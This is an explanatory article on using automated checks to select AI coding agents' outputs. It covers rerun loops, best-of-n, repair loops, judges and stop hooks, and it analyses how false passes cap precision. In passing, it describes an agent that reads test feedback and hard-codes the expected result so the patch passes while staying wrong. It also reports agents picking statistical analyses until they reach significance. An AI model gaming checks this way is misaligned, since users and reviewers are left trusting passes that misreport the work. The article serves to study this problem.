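# Automated checks as selection criteria for AI agent outputs, and how those checks are gamed

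## How automated checks choose among an agent's outputs

For decades, programmers have used automatic checks that read or run new code and report faults to fix before the code goes into the product. AI agents now write a good deal of that code and can make many attempts for little money, so people have begun to use checks to select outputs too. They let the agent continue or start over until a check passes, then keep the output that passed. A *check* here means any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output. A *candidate* is one complete output that a check can judge, such as a program or a patch (a set of changes to existing code).

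An AI agent is a language model inside a program, called a harness, that lets the model use tools. The model writes a request to open a file or run a command, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next request. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, a user asks for a like button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result for the user to review.

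Two runs of an agent on the same task rarely produce the same code. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early pick can lead the agent to open a different file or choose a different design, which shapes the rest of the run. Tools add further variation. Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (2025), describes a common failure from months of unattended runs, in which the agent searches the codebase for a function, wrongly concludes that it does not exist, and writes it again.

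*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article in a series from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gives some idea of how much two runs of the same prompt can differ. (TDD is test-driven development, which means writing each test before the code it tests.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted twice to write a small Python program that turns raw records into a report. One run took 117 turns and ended with 51 tests, and the other took 61 turns and ended with 43. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared four solutions without knowing how each was produced, and ranked these two first and last, with average scores of 7.67 and 6.67. The gap was small, and the experiment had only a handful of runs.

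### What each check takes in and returns

Suppose a company uses a function, `parse_date`, to turn text into dates. Customers type `03/04/2026` and mean 3 April, but the function returns 4 March. A user asks an agent to make the function read such dates day first and raise an error for dates that do not exist, such as `31/02/2026`. The project has three tests for the function: `2026-04-03` must still give 3 April 2026, `03/04/2026` must give the same day, and `31/02/2026` must raise an error.

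| Check | Takes in | Returns | On a patch to `parse_date` |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Linter | Source code, without running it | A list of lines that break a rule of style or safety | A warning about a variable that nothing uses |
| Type checker | Source code and its type declarations, without running it | A list of places where one kind of value turns up and the code needs another | An error because the function returns text and its caller needs a date |
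| Build | Source code and the libraries it depends on | A runnable program, or error messages | An error because the patch imports a library that the project lacks |
| Unit test | One piece of code, an input and the expected result | Pass or fail, usually with both values | A failure: expected 3 April, got 4 March |
| Reward model | The request and one candidate | A single number | 0.8 for one patch, 0.3 for another |
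| Model judge | The request, one or more candidates and some criteria | A verdict, score or ranking, usually with reasons | A preference for the patch with the clearer error message |

A reward model is a neural network trained on examples of better and worse answers, often pairs that people have ranked, to give the better ones higher scores. A model judge is an ordinary language model instructed to evaluate outputs. A test suite is a project's whole collection of tests, and "grader" loosely means any program that scores an output.

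Linters, type checkers and builds normally return the same result each time they run on the same code. So do most tests, unless they depend on something like the clock or the network. A model judge can change its ranking of the same programs. In the Thoughtworks experiment, Opus ranked a program with 75 tests above one with 107 in the first round, then below it in the next two, though neither program had changed. The reversal is less surprising given that the other solutions in the comparison had changed and Opus wrote its own scoring rubric as it went.

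### Four ways to select with a check

A *gate* is a check that a candidate must pass before anyone accepts, merges or delivers it. In the simplest procedure, the gate runs once. The agent works on `parse_date` until the model writes that it has finished, and then the project's server runs the three tests. If they pass, the patch is merged; if they fail, it goes to a person. The agent never sees the test results, and only the model's output determines when it stops. Since there is only one candidate, the gate can be used to accept or reject it, but not to choose among alternatives.

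*Rerun-until-pass* supplies more candidates. The harness makes a clean copy of the code, gives the agent the request and tests the result. Suppose the first patch still reads the month first. The harness discards it, along with the conversation that produced it, and starts again from a clean copy with the same request. The second patch gets `03/04/2026` right but breaks `2026-04-03`, so it is also discarded. The third passes all three tests, and the harness keeps it. Each agent saw only the original request, not the earlier attempts. The process ends when a patch passes the check or when it reaches a limit on attempts or spending that a person has set.

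In *best-of-n*, a person fixes the number of attempts in advance, say five. The harness gives five agents the same request in separate copies of the code, waits for all of them to finish, scores every candidate and keeps the one with the highest score. The agents see neither the scores nor each other's work. Unless the winner must also pass a gate, the harness always keeps a patch, even if the best of the five passes only one test out of three. If three of the patches pass every test, the tests cannot separate them, and only a finer score, such as one from a reward model, can break the tie.

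A *repair loop* revises a single candidate. After the first attempt, the harness runs the tests and adds their output to the agent's conversation, including the line showing that the expected date was 3 April and the result was 4 March. The agent edits the patch, the harness reruns the tests, and both steps repeat until the tests pass or the loop reaches its limit. As in rerun-until-pass, the check decides when to stop, but the agent gets far more information. It learns which test failed and what the expected value was, and it can often read the test code too, since tests are usually files in the project.

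Real systems combine these procedures. A system can run five attempts in parallel, each with its own repair loop. Search programs repeatedly branch from the highest-scoring candidates so far.

### Stop hooks, judges and loops in current tools

Claude Code has the repair loop as a standard feature. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes commands that run at fixed points in a session, including a Stop hook that runs whenever the model finishes responding. The hook can be a script, a single question to another model, or a second agent that reads files and runs commands. If the hook blocks the stop, the working agent receives the reason and continues. In one ready-made example, the second agent runs the test suite and lets the first stop only if all unit tests pass. On the date function, such a hook would send the agent back to work as long as `03/04/2026` came out as 4 March. Claude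 Code overrides the hook after it blocks eight times in a row with no tool call in between.

The `/goal` command does something similar for a single session. The user types a condition in plain words. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation after every turn and judges the condition not yet met, met, or impossible. The documentation gives the example of requiring all tests in one folder to pass and the lint step to be clean. This evaluator does not run commands or open files. For the date function, it would read the test results that the working agent had printed but would not run the tests itself. Anthropic therefore advises users to name one measurable end state and say how the agent should prove it. Users can also add constraints, such as that no other test file may change, and a limit, such as 20 turns.

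The same tests can control more or less strictly when an agent's work ends. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a page in an online guide, lists options ranging from a prompt that asks the agent to run the check and iterate, through a goal condition, to a stop hook that runs the tests as a script and keeps the step open until they pass. The guide also recommends asking the agent for evidence, such as the test output or a screenshot, because a person can inspect that faster than repeat the check.

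Some coding tools can run several attempts at a task in parallel and help the user choose among them. According to Cursor's *Worktrees*, the `/best-of-n` command in Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, gives one task to several models at once, each in its own copy of the code, and the user picks the winner. Version 2.2, from about December 2025, added a judge that compares the solutions after the last agent finishes, recommends one and explains why in a comment. According to a reply in the announcement's thread, apparently from staff, the judge examines the logic of each solution and explores the codebase to confirm that the solution is correct, without specifically favouring small changes, a certain style or low cost. For version 3, Cursor describes a parent agent that only comments on the results, leaving the user to choose one or ask the agent to merge parts of several. Claude Code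 users can also ask for a judge, and a sample prompt from Anthropic requests three parallel solutions to each bug and a judge to review them adversarially.

The crudest arrangement is probably the best known. Huntley calls it Ralph, after the naive boy in *The Simpsons*, and in its purest form it is one line of shell script:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line runs the agent with the same instruction file, restarting it each time it ends. The script has no stop condition, and Huntley watches the output and steps in when it goes wrong. In each pass, the instructions tell the agent to take one item from a to-do list, implement it, run the tests for that piece of code, and commit the change once they pass. Huntley calls the tests, compilers and static analysers that reject bad code "back pressure". Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* describes the same cycle,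 with type checks or other quality checks that must also pass before the agent commits. Each restart wipes the agent's conversation but keeps the files, so Ralph falls somewhere between rerun-until-pass and a repair loop.

*A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) dates Huntley's post to July 2025 and an official Anthropic plugin for the technique to December. Dex disliked the plugin, which works through a stop hook. Dex saw the point of the original as cutting the work into small pieces and giving each one a fresh context, not running forever. By the summer of 2026 the practice was called "loop engineering", and The Pragmatic Engineer's *what is loop engineering* traces it to Huntley's article.

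In *The Coming Loop*, Armin Ronacher (2026) distinguishes the inner loop that every coding agent has from an outer loop run by the harness. The inner loop ends when the model writes that it is done. The harness then decides whether the task is finished, and if not, it continues the session, starts a new one or passes the task to another machine. Ronacher writes that the signal behind this decision need not be objective or binary, as long as it is useful enough to drive another round.

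### Why people select this way

The most obvious reason to use automated checks is that they take little time and money, while human attention is scarce. Three tests on a date function finish in about a second. Anthropic says that even the `/goal` evaluator, which uses a model as the judge, typically adds a negligible amount to the bill compared with the main session. Dan Luu writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that one person with agents can easily generate more code than ten people can review by hand.

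Luu is also comfortable shipping code that no human has reviewed, because of his experience at the chip designer Centaur, where he worked until 2013. Nobody there reviewed code by default. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. This is one engineer's recollection of one firm. Centaur also employed about as many test engineers as designers, and most of its machines were running newly generated tests, so its testing was far more extensive than three fixed tests on a date function.

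People also work differently when another attempt takes little effort. Dex once left a loop running for six hours to make a codebase follow a set of coding standards. The result got good feedback but conflicted with changes colleagues had made in the meantime. Dex concluded that rerunning the loop on the updated code was easier than reconciling the two versions.

And more attempts do solve more tasks. If each attempt produces a correct patch with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then the probability that at least one of $n$ is correct is

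$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.3$, five attempts include at least one success 83% of the time. But attempts by one model on one prompt tend to fail together, so the gain from extra attempts is usually smaller. Suppose the 30% is an average over many tasks, half of which the agent solves 60% of the time and half never. Five attempts then produce a correct patch for only about 49% of the tasks, which is nearly every task the agent can solve. The formula gives only the probability that at least one of the $n$ candidates is correct, not the probability that the check selects a correct one.

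The general worry about relying on a measure in this way is known as Goodhart's law, often shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control.

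## What a pass means once the check has done the choosing

Part of the effect that Goodhart described occurs even when the agent isn't trying to pass the check. Suppose an agent writes patches without knowing that any tests exist, and the harness discards each patch that fails and tries again. The pass rate of the patches it keeps no longer measures their quality, because every one of them has passed.

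In the date function example, if the harness runs the three tests once on a finished patch, the tests measure the patch. The patch exists whether or not it passes, so the user learns something new about it from the result, and can learn about the agent from the pass rate over many such tasks. If the harness instead reruns the agent until the tests pass, the tests select the patch, and the user knows before the agent starts that any patch they receive will have passed.

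### The success formula and its ceiling

Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate is correct, meaning that it does what the user wanted on every input and not only on the inputs in the tests. A correct candidate passes the check with probability $t$. A wrong one passes with probability $f$, the *false-pass rate*. The probability that one attempt yields a candidate that is correct and also passes is

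$$a = tp$$

and the probability that it yields a candidate that passes at all, correct or not, is

$$s = a + f(1-p)$$

In rerun-until-pass, the harness delivers a correct candidate on attempt $k$ if the first $k-1$ candidates all failed the check and candidate $k$ is correct and passes. That has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}a$. Adding this up from the first attempt to the $N$th gives the probability of delivering a correct output within $N$ attempts:

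$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The term in brackets is the probability that at least one of $N$ attempts passes. The fraction $a/s$ is the *precision*, the probability that a candidate is correct given that it passed. More attempts push the bracketed term towards 1 but don't change the precision, so the precision is an upper limit on how often the harness can deliver correct work.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a harness that makes all $N$ attempts and then picks at random among those that passed. The two procedures give the same result because picking at random among the passes is the same as shuffling the candidates and taking the first that passes. So once one candidate has passed, further attempts at the same task add nothing. In simulations on programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first pass matched the success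 of using the whole budget and cost 5–25% less.

Suppose the agent gets the date function right one time in five ($p = 0.2$), and the tests never reject a correct patch ($t = 1$) but accept one wrong patch in ten ($f = 0.1$). One attempt then passes with probability $0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.28$.

| Attempts allowed | A patch passes | A correct patch is the one delivered | Precision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
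| 1 | 28% | 20% | 71% |
| 3 | 63% | 45% | 71% |
| 10 | 96% | 69% | 71% |
| No limit | 100% | 71% | 71% |

Going from one attempt to unlimited attempts raises the pass rate by 72 points and correctness by 51. The other 21 points are wrong patches that pass, which rise from 8% of runs to 29%. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limit for a single task from Bayes' rule. It also shows that the average number of attempts until a pass is $1/s$, about 3.6 here, so the harness gets close to the limit quickly.

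Tests that reject correct patches also lower the ceiling. If they reject half of all correct patches ($t = 0.5$), the ceiling in this example drops from 71% to 56%, because the harness discards good patches and gives bad ones more chances to pass. With a single attempt, such a check can leave the user worse off than no check. Iyengar reports a case of this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. An agent resolved 32.5% of the issues on one attempt, but only 25.1% when a model judge had to approve its patches, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

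The ceiling is hard to detect from the first few attempts. With two attempts at the date function, a perfect check would deliver a correct patch 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the leaky tests above. With ten attempts, the figures are 89% and 69%. Iyengar's general bound is that, after $N$ attempts, the shortfall against a check with no false passes is at most $N$ times the false-pass rate. A team that finds almost no harm from false passes in a loop of two or three attempts has therefore learned little about the same loop with fifty. Dorner and colleagues prove a related result for checks that return a score, which is that accuracy on a small budget places almost no constraint on accuracy on a large one.

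### Why precision falls when tasks differ in difficulty

On a single task, the precision is 71% whether the pass comes on the first attempt or the fifteenth, because each attempt starts from a clean copy and is unaffected by earlier failures. But people run agents on many tasks, and some are much harder than others.

Suppose there are equal numbers of easy tasks, on which the agent is right 60% of the time, and hard tasks, on which it is right 2% of the time, with $t = 1$ and $f = 0.1$ still holding for both. An attempt passes with probability 0.64 on an easy task and 0.118 on a hard one. Of the attempts that pass, 94% are correct on easy tasks but only 17% on hard tasks.

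| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks that end in a pass | Tasks that end in a correct patch | Precision among delivered patches |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 38% | 31% | 82% |
| 10 | 86% | 53% | 62% |
| No limit | 100% | 55% | 55% |

The precision on each kind of task stays the same, but the later passes come almost entirely from the hard tasks. After three attempts, 95% of the easy tasks already have a passing patch, so extra attempts can add few more. On the hard tasks, the share with a passing patch climbs from 12% after one attempt to 72% after ten, and five out of six of those patches are wrong. In this example, a patch that passes on the first attempt is correct 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the third attempt and 17% for the tenth.

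Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real samples and note that it is surprising at first, because samples are drawn independently. They attribute it to most tasks in their data being either easy or hard for a given model, with few in between. Their two-type model uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on short Python problems. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them in 87% of attempts, while 42% are hard and it solves them in 13%. The false-pass rate is 25%. One rejection then raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%.

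Difficulty varies about as sharply in competition maths. Iyengar reports that on 128 problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right in 27% of attempts on average but almost never solves 44 of the problems. Ten attempts therefore include a correct answer 61% of the time, rather than the 96% expected if all the problems were equally hard.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that late passes are worse. The study grouped maths problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted an answer, then had human experts re-mark a random sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% wrong where the model needed two attempts, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. When two language models re-marked the answers, the share marked wrong also rose, but only to 24% and 13%, so a team that audits its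 late passes with another model could miss half or more of the wrong answers. The study covers maths, not code, and the error rate was already high at two attempts, but it rose with further attempts, as the arithmetic predicts.

Rao and colleagues also prove that the share of passes that are false rises with the number of attempts needed. In the extreme case, if one wrong candidate in ten passes and only one attempt in ten passes on a given task, then none of the candidates for that task are correct.

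Extra attempts don't always lower precision. The examples give easy and hard tasks the same false-pass rate. If the hard tasks had much stricter tests, say with $f = 0.001$, then 95% of the passes on them would be correct, and extra attempts would not lower the overall precision. Precision falls when passes are least reliable on the tasks that seldom yield them. That's probably the usual situation, because people don't tend to write better tests for the tasks their agent finds hard, but a team can check this on its own tasks.

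### What the final pass rate can and cannot tell

With one attempt per task, the pass rate tracks the agent's quality. It equals $f + (t-f)p$, so it rises with $p$, and someone who knows $t$ and $f$ can solve for $p$. On the numbers above, an agent that is right 20% of the time passes 28% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time passes 64% of the time. With ten attempts, the pass rates become 96% and just under 100%. An agent that is never right still passes 65% of the time within ten attempts and more than 99% of the time within fifty, so by then the pass rate mostly reflects the number of attempts allowed.

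A reported pass rate should therefore include the number of attempts and the counting rule. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives three figures for each agent from the same three runs per task: the share of tasks where at least one run passed, the average over the runs, and the share where all three passed. The first figure is two to three times the last.

In statistics, the extreme version of this is picking the analysis that gives a significant result. A significance test at the usual 5% level should report an effect in about 5 of 100 datasets that contain none. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes simulations in which coding agents were free to choose among analyses. In one design, the agents' own p-values rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 97 of 99 simulations. The test was the same, but the agents almost never went back to their original analysis when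 it had failed to reach significance, so the 5% rate no longer applied. A corrected test, which replays the agent many times to account for its selection, brought the false rejection rate back to 5.1%. Correcting the rate requires modelling how the agent selected the analysis, which can't be done by examining the chosen analysis more closely.

A pass is still evidence that a patch is correct. Before the tests run, the odds that a patch to the date function is correct are 1 to 4. A correct patch is ten times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a pass moves the odds to 10 to 4, or 71%. A user who reruns the agent until the tests pass is therefore much better off than one who merges the first patch unseen. On a single task, the 71% holds no matter how many independent attempts failed before the one that passed.

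The harness also usually has more information than it reports. The number of attempts a task took is informative, as the two kinds of task show, and is trivial to record. In the mixed example, a reviewer with time for only some of the patches should start with those that passed late, but the label "all tests pass" doesn't show which ones those are.

### Where the assumptions give way

The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that $p$, $t$ and $f$ stay fixed across attempts. Real agents violate both assumptions to some degree.

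The mildest violation is repetition. An agent that writes nearly the same patch five times has made closer to one attempt than five, so pass rate and correctness both climb more slowly than the formula predicts. Iyengar lists such near-duplicates as a limit of the analysis, especially for large $N$. The false-pass rate also depends on the agent as well as the check. On the same unit tests, Iyengar measured an average rate of 1.5% for wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak older model, and 31% for those from GPT-4o. Presumably a stronger model's wrong programs are nearly right, so more of them pass simple tests. A team that moves to a better model therefore can't reuse its old estimate of $f$.

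Reusing one fixed test on different candidates can also make a pass more likely without making the winner any better. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small example that can be adapted to the date function. Suppose users write dates in ten equally common formats, each of ten candidates handles a different one, and the test contains one date in one format. If the harness draws a fresh format for each test, each candidate passes with probability 1/10, and the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 65%. If the harness keeps the same test and tries each candidate in turn, the next candidate's chance of passing rises with each failure, from 1/10 to 1/9 to 1/8, until the last remaining candidate must pass. A pass within ten attempts is then certain, but the winner still handles only a tenth of the dates users type.

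In both versions of that example the candidates ignore the test. A repair loop goes further, because the agent sees the result and edits the same patch in response. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model this with two more probabilities. A revision turns a wrong candidate into a correct one with probability $\alpha$ and breaks a correct one with probability $\beta$. If the loop revises every candidate in every round, the share of correct candidates moves towards

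$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

from whichever side it started. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$ that is 75%, so a loop that starts with 85% correct candidates makes them worse by revising. In a setting built to stress such loops, on grade-school maths problems, a rule that stopped when further repair looked harmful ended 60.6 percentage points higher in true correctness than five fixed rounds of repair. That gap is much larger than an ordinary repair loop is likely to suffer. A loop that stops at the first pass only revises a correct candidate after the check has wrongly rejected it, and sound unit tests seldom do that.

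Wu and colleagues also warn that the acceptance rate can keep rising while true correctness falls. In their equations, the pass rate in any round is $f$ plus $(t - f)$ times the share of correct candidates. As long as $t$ and $f$ stay fixed and $t$ is larger, the pass rate and the share of correct candidates rise and fall together on average. They can move in opposite directions only if the error rates change, and feedback is an obvious way to change $f$. If the test output shows that `03/04/2026` should give 3 April 2026, the agent can add a line that returns that date for that string. The patch then passes but is as wrong as before. If such feedback raises the false-pass rate in the first example from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves $p$ at 0.2, the ceiling falls from 71% to 33%. A search that keeps branching from the highest-scoring candidates can also raise $f$, even if no agent reads the tests,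 because it builds on the wrong programs that come closest to passing.

So the ceiling $a/s$ is a best guess for blind resampling. For loops with feedback it is only a starting point, because feedback can raise both $p$ and $f$. Which rises more depends on the agent and on how much of the task the check covers.

### More correct outputs, and more wrong ones

Many practitioners would reply that they want working code and don't care much what a pass rate means. Extra attempts do produce more working code. In the mixed example, going from one attempt to ten raises the share of tasks with a correct patch from 31% to 53%.

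Experiments with real agents support this, even where the check is poor. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents wrote their own test suites for simulated customer-service and app-use tasks and used the verdicts to decide when to retry. Even after calibration, the suites passed 13% to 53% of the failed attempts, depending on the task set. Retrying still raised the true success rate by 1.0 to 4.6 percentage points, and on average the retries lost less than one task per run. The formula predicts roughly this result, because the agents already succeeded most of the time and retried only 20–39% of the tasks.

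Selection can also do almost no harm when the check is close to the real goal. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents built predictive models, and the policy kept whichever attempt scored best on an evaluation dataset that the agents had used. On separate held-out data, the models chosen this way did almost as well as models chosen on the held-out data itself. But on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, choosing from ten attempts instead of making one raised the score by only 0.0136, and the main benefit was protection against an unlucky run.

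Whether extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a false pass does. For every 100 tasks in the mixed example, going from one attempt to ten yields about 22 more correct patches and 26 more wrong ones that pass the check. Going from ten attempts to no limit yields about 2 more correct patches and 12 more wrong ones that pass. The extra attempts may be worthwhile if a reviewer will catch the wrong patches in a minute, but not if the patches go straight into a payment system.

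To make this exact, count each correct patch as worth 1, let each false pass cost $c$, and score a task with no passing patch as 0. On a single task with a known $p$, the answer is all or nothing. In the first example there are 2.5 correct patches for every false pass, so attempts pay at any number if $c$ is below 2.5 and never pay if it is above. With easy and hard tasks mixed together, there is a best number of attempts in between:

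| Cost of a false pass, $c$ | Best number of attempts | Average value per task at that number | Average value per task with no limit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | No limit | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.19 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.03 | −1.23 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −3.02 |

The first few attempts mostly solve the easy tasks, where passes are reliable. Later attempts mostly add false passes on hard tasks. These figures include no penalty for extra attempts, so the limit comes entirely from the false passes.

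Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on real programs. For each of several models, they drew 200 samples per problem, shuffled the order 1,000 times, and recorded the average value for every limit up to 200 attempts, with the penalty for a false pass set to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, and at a high enough penalty it was zero. The share of false passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, which allowed many more attempts when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain this difference. These are older models on short problems, and the exact limits won't carry over to current agents.

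Stroebl and colleagues also don't claim to know how much harm a false pass does in any actual deployment. Assigning zero to an unfinished task is also a choice. If an engineer loses an afternoon to a failed task, giving up does harm too, and the best limit is higher. A team can estimate both harms, but it also needs $f$, which it can't get from the check that selected the patches. Somebody has to sample the patches that passed and find out by other means how many are wrong.

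## Unit tests as the selector: what the experiments found

To find out how many passing programs are wrong, researchers usually run a more thorough set of tests on them or have a person read them. They did this for automated program repair (software that fixes bugs in other software) well before language models could write useful code. Program repair researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes all the tests the repair program had, and *correct* if it does what the developers intended. A patch to `parse_date` that passes all three tests but crashes on `3/4/2026`, which has no leading zeros, is plausible but not correct.

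*Smart Contract Repair* (2019), a study of automatic fixes for programs that run on a blockchain, explains why passing the tests doesn't make a patch correct. Nobody has a complete formal description of what the program should do, so the repair tool works from a partial one, usually a set of tests. A patch can pass all of them and still fail a test outside the set. The researchers therefore called a patch correct only after a person had analysed it.

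### Program repair before language models

The best-known early repair systems made many small edits to a faulty program, ran the tests on each version and kept one that passed. GenProg searched for edits with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines the more promising ones, while RSRepair tried edits at random. In effect, both systems reran a generator until its output passed the tests, and the generator had very little knowledge of programming built into it.

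For years, researchers mostly judged these systems by how many bugs they produced a passing patch for. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) credits two studies with changing this. Smith and colleagues studied correctness in its own right, which earlier work had seldom done. In 2015, Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard re-examined the patches from GenProg, RSRepair and a third system, AE, and found that the overwhelming majority of the plausible patches were incorrect. The incorrect patches had *overfitted* the tests, meaning they worked on the tested inputs but didn't do what the developers wanted.

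*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) attributes this to the relative abundance of plausible but wrong patches. Suppose one edit in 10,000 is correct and the tests reject 999 of every 1,000 wrong edits. By the precision formula, about ten wrong edits then pass for every correct one, so only 9% of the passing edits are correct. Better searching doesn't obviously help, since GenProg's genetic algorithm did no better than random search on some of the benchmarks. The 2016 paper concludes that generate-and-validate systems need information besides the tests.

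To catch overfitted patches, some researchers wrote tools that generate extra test inputs. Others trained models to recognise patches that are likely to be correct, and Prophet was the first system to use such a model while generating patches. A modern language model has learned far more about what correct code looks like, so a much larger share of its candidates are correct before any testing. In the example above, raising that share from one in 10,000 to one in ten would raise the precision from 9% to 99% with the same tests, if the false-pass rate stayed constant. Later experiments found that a better generator also changes the false-pass rate.

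### How far repeated attempts raise the pass rate

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, up to 250 independent attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues each fixable by changing one file. The share of issues with at least one passing patch rose from 15.9% after one attempt to 56% after 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43%.

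The extra attempts could even save money. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the set for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same harness, solved 26.7% for $51.

Brown and colleagues found that growth of this kind often follows a regular curve. If $c$ is the share of tasks with at least one passing candidate and $k$ is the number of attempts, then

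$$\log c \approx a k^{b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Drawing the curve through the SWE-bench Lite results for one and 250 attempts gives $a \approx -1.84$ and $b \approx -0.21$. It then predicts 27% after five attempts, a little below the measured 29.6%. It also predicts about 65% after 1,000 attempts, so quadrupling the budget would add only nine points, if the curve holds that far.

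All these figures count patches that pass the benchmark's tests. Brown and colleagues distinguish *coverage*, the share of tasks for which at least one candidate is right, from the ability to pick the right one. For code, they mostly treat picking as solved, because tests can check every candidate automatically. But the same tests select the patch and grade it, so a false pass counts as a success. The 56% is the share of issues with at least one patch that passes the tests, and the share with a correct patch could be lower. A user with an open issue would also have to select with weaker tests, because the benchmark's tests come from the developers' fix, and an open issue doesn't have one yet.

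### Selecting with the original tests and grading with better ones

Stroebl and colleagues selected programs using the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems with a few tests each. To decide whether a selected program was correct, they ran the extended tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which cover many more inputs. They used at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model, and 50 per MBPP problem. The models ranged from small open ones such as Vicuna-7B up to GPT-4o. After removing problems with broken or inconsistent tests, the researchers had 150 problems from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP.

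The programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones mostly contain ordinary bugs. One HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a program from CodeGen-6B also turned every number into an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. On another problem, Code Llama 7B had to sort a string of number words and dropped any word that appeared twice. GPT-3.5 had to subtract the first odd number in a list from the first even one and returned the absolute value, which is wrong whenever the odd number is larger. The researchers read ten randomly chosen false passes and found mostly logic errors and unhandled edge cases, along with programs too slow for large inputs.

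According to the success formula, the share of tasks that end in a correct program approaches the model's precision as the number of attempts grows without limit. Stroebl and colleagues compared this limit for each model with GPT-4o's single-attempt score. The limit decreased nearly linearly as models' single-attempt accuracy decreased. For models below a certain accuracy, the limit was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt score, so no number of attempts would let them catch up.

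In their two-type model, which divides tasks into easy and hard, Llama 3.1 8B is right on 56% of first attempts and reaches 72% with unlimited attempts. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time on one attempt would stay ahead however many times the harness reran Llama. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that many attempts from a weak model can beat one from a strong model, because they graded outputs with the same tests used to select them, so the limit would not appear in their results.

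Most of the incorrect programs that passed the tests came from a subset of the problems. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and weak and strong models differed more on these problems. A team would probably gain more from improving the tests for these problems than from generating more attempts.

In the researchers' two-type model, the best number of attempts is five or fewer when one false pass cancels the benefit of four correct programs. It drops to zero for almost every language model when a false pass cancels the benefit of ten. GPT-4o gained little from extra attempts whatever the penalty for a false pass, because its early attempts solved most of the problems it could solve.

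False passes also had worse code style, which the tests didn't measure. In a separate experiment, Stroebl and colleagues told the models to follow a style rule, such as naming variables in `camelCase`, commenting every line, or keeping lines under 70 characters. Programs that passed only the original tests broke these rules more often than programs that passed both sets, for every model and every rule. Hard problems could cause both the bugs and the style violations, since a model that struggles with the logic may lose track of the other instructions. Still, a reviewer might use a broken style rule as an easily checked sign that a passing patch deserves a closer look.

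The reliability of these results depends on the extended tests. The researchers assume that a program that passes them is correct, and say that the gaps would only be larger if some of those programs were wrong. But extended tests can also reject good programs, in which case the true gaps would be smaller. The researchers removed 28 MBPP problems on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because of a bug in how the benchmark compared large numbers. Some doubtful cases remain. In one problem, the task is to find all words of at least four characters, and GPT-3.5's program counts as a false pass because it returns `long.` with the full stop attached, even though the task description doesn't mention punctuation.

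Stroebl and colleagues first posted the study in 2024 and revised it in March 2026, but GPT-4o is still the strongest model in it, and every task is to write a single function. The study also left out the test suites written by language models that many agents now rely on. The researchers expect some of those tests to reject correct programs, a problem their own set-up excluded.

### Why a better model's mistakes pass more often

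In October 2026, Iyengar measured each model's false-pass rate on the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, covering 17 models on HumanEval and ten on MBPP. The more accurate models almost always had higher false-pass rates. The rank correlation was 0.97 on HumanEval and 0.95 on MBPP, where 1 means the two orderings are identical. Because the programs are the same, this result supports the earlier analysis but adds little independent evidence. Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests against its public and full tests, and found the same ordering among the three models there.

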